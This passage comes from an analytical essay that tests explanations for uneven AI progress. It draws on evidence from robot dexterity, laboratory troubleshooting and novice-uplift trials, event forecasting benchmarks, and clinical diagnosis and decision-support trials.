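He also considers internet video as a source of training data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but researchers can't reliably recover precise finger and object movements from flat images. He recommends putting robots to work on narrow jobs and saving the data. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. Its machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, and a person helps when one drops a package.

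### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that developers are collecting the wrong data. He says machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades finding ways to record and transmit them for people. No comparable technology exists for touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure planned to train humanoids mainly on video of people working, but video doesn't record what the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand detect.

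His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, the same task takes her four times as long, with many failed attempts.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. The woman with numbed fingertips did eventually light the match, but she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice.

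A recent result bears directly on his example. In November, ROBOTERA (2026) announced that GR00T 2, a robot model from the chip company NVIDIA, succeeded 75% of the time at a task that included striking a match and lighting a lamp, and 60% and 80% of the time at two food-preparation tasks. People demonstrated the tasks wearing a glove-like exoskeleton that records fingertip force as well as movement. ROBOTERA sells the robot hand used in the tests, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts.

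If the figures hold up, they support Brooks's claim that touch data matters but weaken his argument that collecting it will take so long. They also suggest that touch is partly a skill that could be recorded but hadn't been, which favors the data-abundance explanation. A system with a 75% success rate is still far from a profitable product.

### What the robot-data companies claim

Generalist reported in 2025 that the error of its models shrinks predictably as their training data grows:

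error = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. The formula has the same form as the one Farboodi and colleagues use for the whole economy. The error measures how well the model predicts the next movement in a recording, not whether a robot can finish a job, so Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots. It found that more pretraining raised success rates. Its smallest models stopped improving as data grew, and the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the amount.

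The company's April results compare three systems. Its newer model, GEN-1, needed about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

If the company's figures are right, the rise from the first column to the second is good evidence that recorded data helps. The rise to 99% isn't good evidence of this, because the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the dataset roughly doubled. If failures had fallen in inverse proportion to the data, the rate would still have been about 18%. Generalist also used more computing power, new algorithms and RL from the robots' own experience, and it doesn't separate their effects. It says some other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%.

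Physical Intelligence, a rival start-up, has published more about transfer. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) describes a pair of industrial arms that folded laundry, although the training data contained no laundry folding by those arms. The model succeeded as often as expert operators who were controlling the arms remotely for the first time. The operators had practised on the original, much smaller robot and averaged 375 hours of remote-operation experience.

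The same model had more trouble with an air fryer. When told to load a sweet potato, it made several false starts and completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person gave step-by-step instructions. The company searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related public data. The company thinks the model combined these with general knowledge from the web.

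Practice also contributed. Physical Intelligence had used RL on real robots to train specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It then added the data from that training to its general model, which matched the specialists' success rates. In March 2026, the company also reported that a few hours of data from practice on real robots could speed up their work on precise tasks.

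### Independent tests

Outside tests give less favorable results. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four publicly available models on a real robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. His employer, Positronic, trained all four on the same 13 hours of demonstrations and hid from the operator which model was running.

The best model reached 13.8% of the throughput of a person controlling the same arm remotely. The measure averages the time per item and counts a permanent failure, such as a dropped item nobody can recover, as 240 seconds. The figure depends heavily on such choices. Positronic's April slides, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), put the best model at 5%.

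The comparison with a remote operator also bears on Brooks's argument about touch. The operator used the same gripper as the models, and remote operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Missing touch therefore probably explains little of the sevenfold gap on these objects. But the test covered only picking and placing, and the models were older than π0.7 and GEN-1. Positronic also used each model's standard training recipe, which may have limited some models' performance.

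Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 well-known papers on robot models and found that they typically ran only 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Generalist's runs are longer, but most are still too short to prove 99% reliability. A robot that folds 86 T-shirts in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 3.4%, at 95% confidence. The company's longest run, more than 1,800 blocks packed in a row, is long enough to put the failure rate for that task below about 0.2%.

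Public leaderboards don't clearly favor one explanation either. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 has stayed near the top of several rankings, almost certainly in part because the company trained it on tens of thousands of hours of real robot data. That supports the data abundance explanation, though the post compares models that differ in many other ways.

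General language models have recently become competitive in simulated tests. On a simulated benchmark run by NVIDIA, the top two entries are agents built on language models, with success rates of 86.0% and 57.1%. The best entry of any other type scored 51.0%. *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (机器最前线, 2026), a trade column, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 succeeded on 64.9% of simulated attempts on another benchmark, RoboDojo, up from 27.6% for its predecessor.

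These gains fit the baseline view, since nobody trained Fable 5.2 specifically for the robot work. They probably reflect better planning more than better handling. According to the column, Fable 5.2 updates its plan once or twice a second, while fingers need 20 to 100 corrections a second to hold a slipping object. In a test on a real robot arm, a language model playing a board game dropped or misplaced pieces 14 times.

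### Data, simulators or practice

Recorded data is probably the main reason robots can now handle a wider range of objects. Pretrained models learn new tasks from about an hour of robot data and sometimes transfer a skill to a different robot. Practice on real robots seems to matter most for making a known task fast and reliable. Simulators have contributed least to object handling so far, though they are useful for testing plans. NVIDIA itself warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulation may only have memorized the setup.

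This argument rests mostly on the companies' own figures, and the companies rarely change one ingredient at a time. An independent laboratory could do so by giving one copy of a model 20 more hours of human demonstrations and another copy 20 hours of scored practice, then comparing their failure rates on the same task. A clearly lower failure rate after practice would support the verifiability explanation, while the opposite result would support data abundance.

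The effect of money is harder to separate from the other causes, because money pays for both demonstrations and practice. Tesla and Figure offer a better test of the commercial-effort explanation if they keep to their plan of training on video alone. If their robots can soon button shirts and strike matches as reliably as robots trained on fingertip force data, Brooks is wrong about touch, and heavy spending on ordinary video was enough. If they stall while the robots with touch data improve, money couldn't make up for the missing touch data.

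## Troubleshooting laboratory protocols

Laboratory scientists need manual skill, but much of their job is working out why an experiment failed, which is the standard example of tacit knowledge in research.

Suppose a biologist follows a written protocol exactly and her cells still die overnight. Someone may have left a bottle out of the fridge, the incubator door may not seal properly, or she may have handled the cells too roughly. Protocols rarely mention such causes because they describe what to do when things go well, and journals mostly publish experiments that worked. An experienced colleague might guess the cause by looking at the dish without being able to explain how, which is the kind of skill Polanyi and Autor had in mind. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, thinks AI systems have the same limitation as written protocols. He says the protocols they write are usually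 not very good and are more like recipes, according to Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), a column about a feature in *Nature*.

If tacit knowledge explains uneven capability, models should do badly at troubleshooting, and beginners who consult one should gain little at the bench. If data abundance explains it, models should do well wherever people have described their failures, and biologists have described many of theirs in online forums, doctoral theses and methods papers. If verifiability explains it, progress should be fast where an experiment gives a quick, measurable result, and slow where the result takes weeks or needs an expert to interpret it.

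### Written tests against experts

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in 2025. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting and excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test includes 172 questions that require interpreting an image and 107 that are text only. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

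OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run the bench trial described below. The experts' low score suggests that the answers are not common knowledge even among people who do this work, so o3's result is strong evidence against the simple forecast that models will fail at troubleshooting.

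The test is weaker evidence against the tacit-knowledge explanation as a whole. Each question's author had to be able to write down the answer, so the test leaves out any cause that experts recognize but can't describe. As with written medical cases, the author has also already picked out the symptoms that matter, which may be the hardest step in the lab.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run similar tests with its own questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, experts scored 44% on open-ended troubleshooting questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model AISI tested could do so. The best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which would be a score of about 83% if the comparison is with the biology score. Language models marked the answers,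 and AISI is still working on how to validate their marking.

AISI also tested troubleshooting from photographs of problems a beginner would meet, such as contamination or an odd instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first outscored them in mid-2025. A photograph therefore captures some of what an experienced scientist sees in a dish, and a model can learn to interpret it.

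Tests from 2026 are closer to the decisions scientists make, and models do worse on them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the private records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The agent gets everything the laboratory knew at some point in the project and has to choose the next step. A grader compares its choice with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%.

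Reilly and colleagues report that the agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. With a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the data-abundance explanation, because the agents knew the relevant facts but didn't see which ones mattered. It fits Polanyi's view that knowing the textbook is different from applying it. But 20 tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, and the researchers reworked any task that proved trivial. The decision a laboratory actually made also isn't always the only good one.

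OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026, gives a reason to distrust older tests. Many of those tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the knowledge models show on written tests helps people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and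 OpenAI.

Participants worked alone on five molecular biology tasks, ranging from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who scored their samples did not know which group each person was in.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference means very little, because two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

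Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Biologists and expert forecasters in a companion survey predicted 27% and 12%. The actual rates were far lower in both groups, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

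The researchers found more signs that AI helped when they looked at individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

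After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from AI reducing a beginner's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

This interval is too wide to distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a defender of the tacit-knowledge explanation had predicted no effect (a ratio of 1) and a defender of the data-abundance explanation had predicted that AI would double success (a ratio of 2). The estimate lies almost exactly halfway between these predictions on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for ratios. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on that scale, the result is about equally probable under both predictions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result should barely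 change a reader's mind. It is, however, strong evidence against the prediction that mid-2025 models would make beginners five times as successful.

The group without AI provides better evidence on tacit knowledge. More than half of its members learned to grow cells from online resources alone, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much of this skill seems hard to write down but possible to show on video, much as demonstrations teach robots movements that nobody can describe.

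### Why good answers did little at the bench

Other studies have found that AI helps beginners much more with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. UK AISI found that AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

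| What beginners did | Effect of AI, compared with the internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate | |
| Writing a protocol (UK AISI) | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| A typical bench task (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Three core bench tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |

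The studies used different tasks and models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. An odds ratio also looks larger than the change in success rate it describes. If 20% of people without AI wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% did with AI, or 2.7 times as many. Even so, the gap between on-screen and lab-bench results is large.

The tacit-knowledge explanation easily accounts for this, since a chatbot can help only with the written part of the work. But a beginner may also get worse answers than a test would suggest. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, so the models had no image of what had gone wrong.

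The advice was often wrong, too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed because they lacked manual skill.

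Many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56).

If all 60 people had made a workable choice and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose well were probably better at the rest of the task too. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so manual skill and judgment could be a large obstacle.

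Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If wrong advice held the beginners back, repeating the trial with 2026 models should show a much larger benefit. If a lack of unwritten skill held them back, the benefit should stay small. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up, according to a METR author, who would like to see a new trial about every six months.

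UK AISI says that, in its internal studies, beginners with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It hasn't published the details, and persistence might explain the link, since persistent people might both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture.

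Professional scientists use AI a lot but also seem to get less help from it with laboratory work, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The reason need not be tacit knowledge. It could be the time cells take to grow, which good advice doesn't shorten.

### Closed-loop experiments

AI has done better in laboratories where robots do the manual work and instruments return numerical results. In a closed loop, a model proposes experiments, an automated laboratory runs them, and the model uses the measurements to plan the next round.

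OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a closed loop that the company built with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory, to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one reduced the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous best published result. The accompanying paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27% increase in the amount of protein per liter.

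The task has most of Wei's properties of a good check. The chosen protein glows, so an instrument can estimate its amount from the brightness. Robots can test thousands of mixtures in a round, and each mixture gets a continuous score. Repeating a test reduces the effect of noise in any single experiment. As with AlphaEvolve, the check guided the search, and the work didn't depend on retraining the model.

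The project doesn't isolate the effect of checking, though. GPT-5 started to beat the previous best result immediately after it got a computer to analyze data and a web browser to find relevant papers. Published human work may therefore have mattered as much as the measurements. OpenAI compared its result with an earlier published one, and that comparison doesn't show how well a conventional optimization program would have done with the same 36,000 tests.

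The system also improved a mixture that already worked, rather than diagnosing a failure. OpenAI says that people still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents, and that laboratory work involves practical details that need experienced operators. OpenAI tested only one protein, and one that doesn't glow would need another kind of measurement, which could be slower or more expensive. The result is good evidence for the verifiability explanation in experiments that robots can run and instruments can score, but it does little to show that AI can replace a colleague who looks at a dish and guesses what happened.

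### Planting the fault

Researchers can check a diagnosis if they introduced the fault themselves, because they already know the right answer. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that corrects errors in written protocols, including errors that researchers introduced on purpose. Its developers have not yet validated it with real experiments. *Words to World* (2026) describes a simulated biology laboratory in which a program can introduce hidden faults. The model receives only camera images, chooses one operation at a time and has to check the state of the experiment again after an uncertain result.

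A developer could run many such tests and use the scores for RL, so the verifiability explanation implies that models should quickly get better at diagnosing simulated faults. It is harder to predict whether the skill transfers to a real laboratory, because a simulation contains only the faults that somebody thought to include, and the troublesome causes in real work are often ones that nobody had thought of.

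Researchers could use planted faults to measure the tacit part of the skill directly. They would hide a fault, such as an incubator set to the wrong temperature, in each of 100 real experiments and ask a model for the cause under three conditions. First it would see only the written notes, then the notes and photographs, and finally it could also request any check. Experienced scientists in the room would diagnose the same experiments.

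Suppose the scientists find 80 of the faults and the model finds 30 from the notes alone. If the model reaches 75 once it can request checks, it had mainly lacked information that people could record. If it stays near 35 even with the notes, photographs and checks, the scientists are using something that these don't capture, as the tacit-knowledge explanation predicts.

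## Forecasting and clinical outcomes, where the answer comes late

Researchers who plant a fault can check a diagnosis of it immediately. In event forecasting and medicine, the right answer can be just as definite but may take months or years to arrive. Anyone can check an election forecast after the count, and a doctor can see whether a patient is alive five years after an operation.

Under verifier's law, a good check takes seconds, so a strict reading predicts slow progress in both fields. The data-abundance explanation predicts faster progress, because newspapers, statistical agencies and hospitals have recorded outcomes for decades. Which prediction is right depends largely on whether those records can substitute for checks on outcomes that aren't known yet.

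### Old events as an answer key

A developer can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that have already happened. A model's pretraining text ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff is January 2025, the model has to forecast whether oil will cost more than $70 in June 2025, but the developer can look up the price. The developer can score the forecast immediately and ask the same question a thousand more times, which also meets Karpathy's condition that a model can start again.

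*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in this way. The model gave a probability p that an event would happen and received this reward:

reward = −(p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and y, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

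Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. The table shows the Brier scores for three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast gets the best average score, so a model gains nothing by overstating its confidence. Much reinforcement learning instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on that reward will probably become overconfident.

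A single outcome is a poor check, though, because in the example the forecaster who says 90% gets the better score 70% of the time. Someone who says 70% beats someone who says 60% by only 0.01 on average, and it would take about 340 such questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Wei's low-noise property therefore holds only across many questions, which an archive can supply.

Training on old questions seems to help. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early attempts improved Brier scores by 5–10%, but also that models can drift toward forecasts of 0% or 100% if trained too long. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with several reward formulas on 965 questions kept out of training. Every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model, and the version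 trained on the Brier score had the best.

The Brier score works less well as a reward on hard questions. A model with low confidence in its answer gets almost the same score whether the answer is right or wrong, so it learns little from being right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used about 50,000 training questions, added a point for each correct answer. This improved accuracy without making the Brier score worse.

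Developers can also train on events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model that searched for evidence on open questions and was rewarded once the answers were known. Its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight consecutive days of training, so a delay of a few days evidently does not greatly hinder RL.

### When the answer leaks

Testing on old events is fair only if the model has no access to the answer. The answer can leak into the pretraining data, for example if the developer has the wrong cutoff date for the model. It can also leak through search, when someone updates a web page after the event but the page keeps its old date.

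Even a little leakage, where search results reveal the answers, can change a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published claims, describes a system that scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. A system as good as the superforecasters would score 0.108 if it saw the answers to 2.7% of the questions. Since a system may run many searches for each question, leakage in 1.65% of results could affect more than 2.7% of questions.

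Careful developers try to block leaks when they test on old events. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a four-layer defense, and its system scored 71.0 on an adjusted index where the superforecaster median is 70.9. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. Developers then have to wait for the answers to score the test, but they can still train on old events.

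### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking only about the future. It poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. A program generates half of them from sources such as economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

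In autumn 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The gap closed slightly before that central date. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

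The test could have missed a real difference, so "indistinguishable" does not mean equally accurate. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so they and the newest systems have answered none of the same questions, and the benchmark compares them indirectly, through models that came in between. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

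Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who points out that, with several AI systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the statistical point is sound.

The other problem is that a system can score well on market questions by copying the market. When Bastani and colleagues included market prices in the prompts, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they received, and that none reliably beat it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it. Parity between the two on these questions may therefore mean only that both stay close to an accurate market price.

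The Metaculus Cup is a more direct contest, because people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same months. On September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Typical questions asked what Brent crude oil would cost or whether a US state would restrict data-center development.

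Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for the longest, which probably favors a program that can check the news around the clock. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus (2026) found in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The cup is therefore strong evidence that AI can beat a large field of keen forecasters, but weaker evidence that it can beat the best professionals.

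### What made the forecasters better

The strict verifiability explanation predicts slow progress, which looks wrong for questions that resolve within months. But training on old events may not have caused the progress. General models with no extra training or tools have also improved on ForecastBench, by about 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions when they can't see the price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. Both findings fit the baseline explanation.

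Jeffrey Liang's cup win also suggests that specialized spending matters less than one might expect. He estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But he relied on general models that had cost far more to develop, so his win is weak evidence about commercial effort as a whole.

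Developers can use past events to improve a forecasting system without training a model on them. Hindustan Times describes how start-ups give their systems snapshots of past data, change the instructions and check whether the forecasts would have improved. Human forecasters can't retry past events in this way because they can't forget the outcome.

The tacit-knowledge explanation also did poorly here. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that models lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from living. But he now thinks such judgment matters less in forecasting than he once thought. He argues that people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, and that a model can do the analysis instead. If he is right, some tacit skill is a shortcut that a model doesn't need, because it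 can do the full analysis quickly.

Long-range forecasts are harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% within about five minutes, but nobody can score that forecast for 14 years. Testing a 14-year forecast on past events would require a model with no training data from after about 2012, and no leading model has a cutoff that early. Testing on past events can therefore shorten a wait of months much more easily than a wait of decades.

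### The missing alternative in medical records

Hospitals have enormous archives of outcomes, but these are less useful for choosing treatments than past election results are for forecasting. An election result can be used to score any probability a forecaster could have given a candidate, from 0% to 100%. But a patient's recovery is evidence only about the treatment she received, because nobody knows what would have happened to her under another one.

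The invented figures below show how this can mislead. Doctors treat 1,000 patients and give a drug mostly to the sickest.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 90 of 300 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 95 of 400 (24%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |

The drug reduces deaths among both mild and severe cases, yet patients who took it died more often overall because sicker patients were more likely to get it. A model could learn from these records to predict deaths accurately and still wrongly advise against the drug. An analyst can correct the error if the records state how sick each patient was, but they may not contain enough information if doctors judged this partly from how a patient looked. Missing tacit knowledge can therefore introduce errors into the answers used to grade a model as well as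 into its training examples.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes the same difficulty in a system that sends messages to departments. The outcome shows whether the system chose the right department, but if it chose wrongly, the outcome doesn't show which one was right. An RL system can cope by trying another department next time. A hospital can't let a model try treatments on patients freely, so researchers usually need a randomized trial, which assigns the treatment by chance so that the two groups are alike on average.

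Forecasters face a version of the problem with conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. After the election, they can observe only what happens under the actual winner. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the paper thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. This suggests that the unobserved outcome causes trouble even in a field where AI is otherwise strong, although the systems also seemed to misunderstand the questions.

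A hospital alarm raises questions about both forecasting and clinical outcomes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study of a system that called an emergency team when a machine-learning model judged that a patient was getting worse. Researchers can use old records to check whether the model predicts deterioration. The records can't directly show whether calling the team saves lives, because they don't include what would have happened to the same patients without the call. Deaths fell, but the study found only an association, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

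### Diagnosis with real patients

Diagnosis is closer to forecasting than to treatment, because a patient usually either has a disease or doesn't, whatever the doctor guesses. A blood test or scan can often settle the matter within days, and its result can be used to score any diagnosis the doctor might have made.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tests AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms. It reports results for 98 patients at a Boston clinic who chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, a panel of doctors used each patient's record to decide the final diagnosis.

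That diagnosis was among the first seven on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Doctors who didn't know whether a person or AMIE had written each list rated the two about equally good, but they rated the clinic doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The final diagnoses used to score AMIE were imperfect. A test confirmed the diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 cases, and many of the other diagnoses were a doctor's best judgment about an illness that may have cleared up by itself. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the clinic doctors could review AMIE's conversation before the appointment in 44 cases, so its suggestions may have influenced the diagnosis later counted as correct. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the cases that a test confirmed.

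AMIE had to gather the information itself, so the result is some evidence against the tacit-knowledge forecast that models will do much worse with patients than with written cases. But the patients could all describe one main complaint in a typed chat, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made anyone healthier. Google's larger randomized study with the healthcare provider Included Health was ongoing in August 2026, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

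### A trial that measured patients' health

A trial in Kenya has measured patients' health directly. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics around Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

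In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

| Result | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
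| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Reviewers judged the diagnosis appropriate | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Reviewers judged the treatment plan appropriate | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the interval around that estimate includes the possibility of no effect. The clinicians' written work clearly improved, and their patients' health may have improved a little, though the trial's results are too uncertain to confirm that.

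The gap between good notes and better health is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as HealthBench, which grade answers, not outcomes. OpenAI says HealthBench scores doubled between GPT-4o and its later model o3, but that increase doesn't show whether o3 would have prevented more treatment failures in Nairobi.

The trial measured how much the tool helped in practice, not what the model could do. Experts reviewed 1,000 serious warnings and rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 19.5% of those cases. A 14-day limit also misses benefits that take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinician credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, but the benefit of such an early diagnosis might not appear for years.

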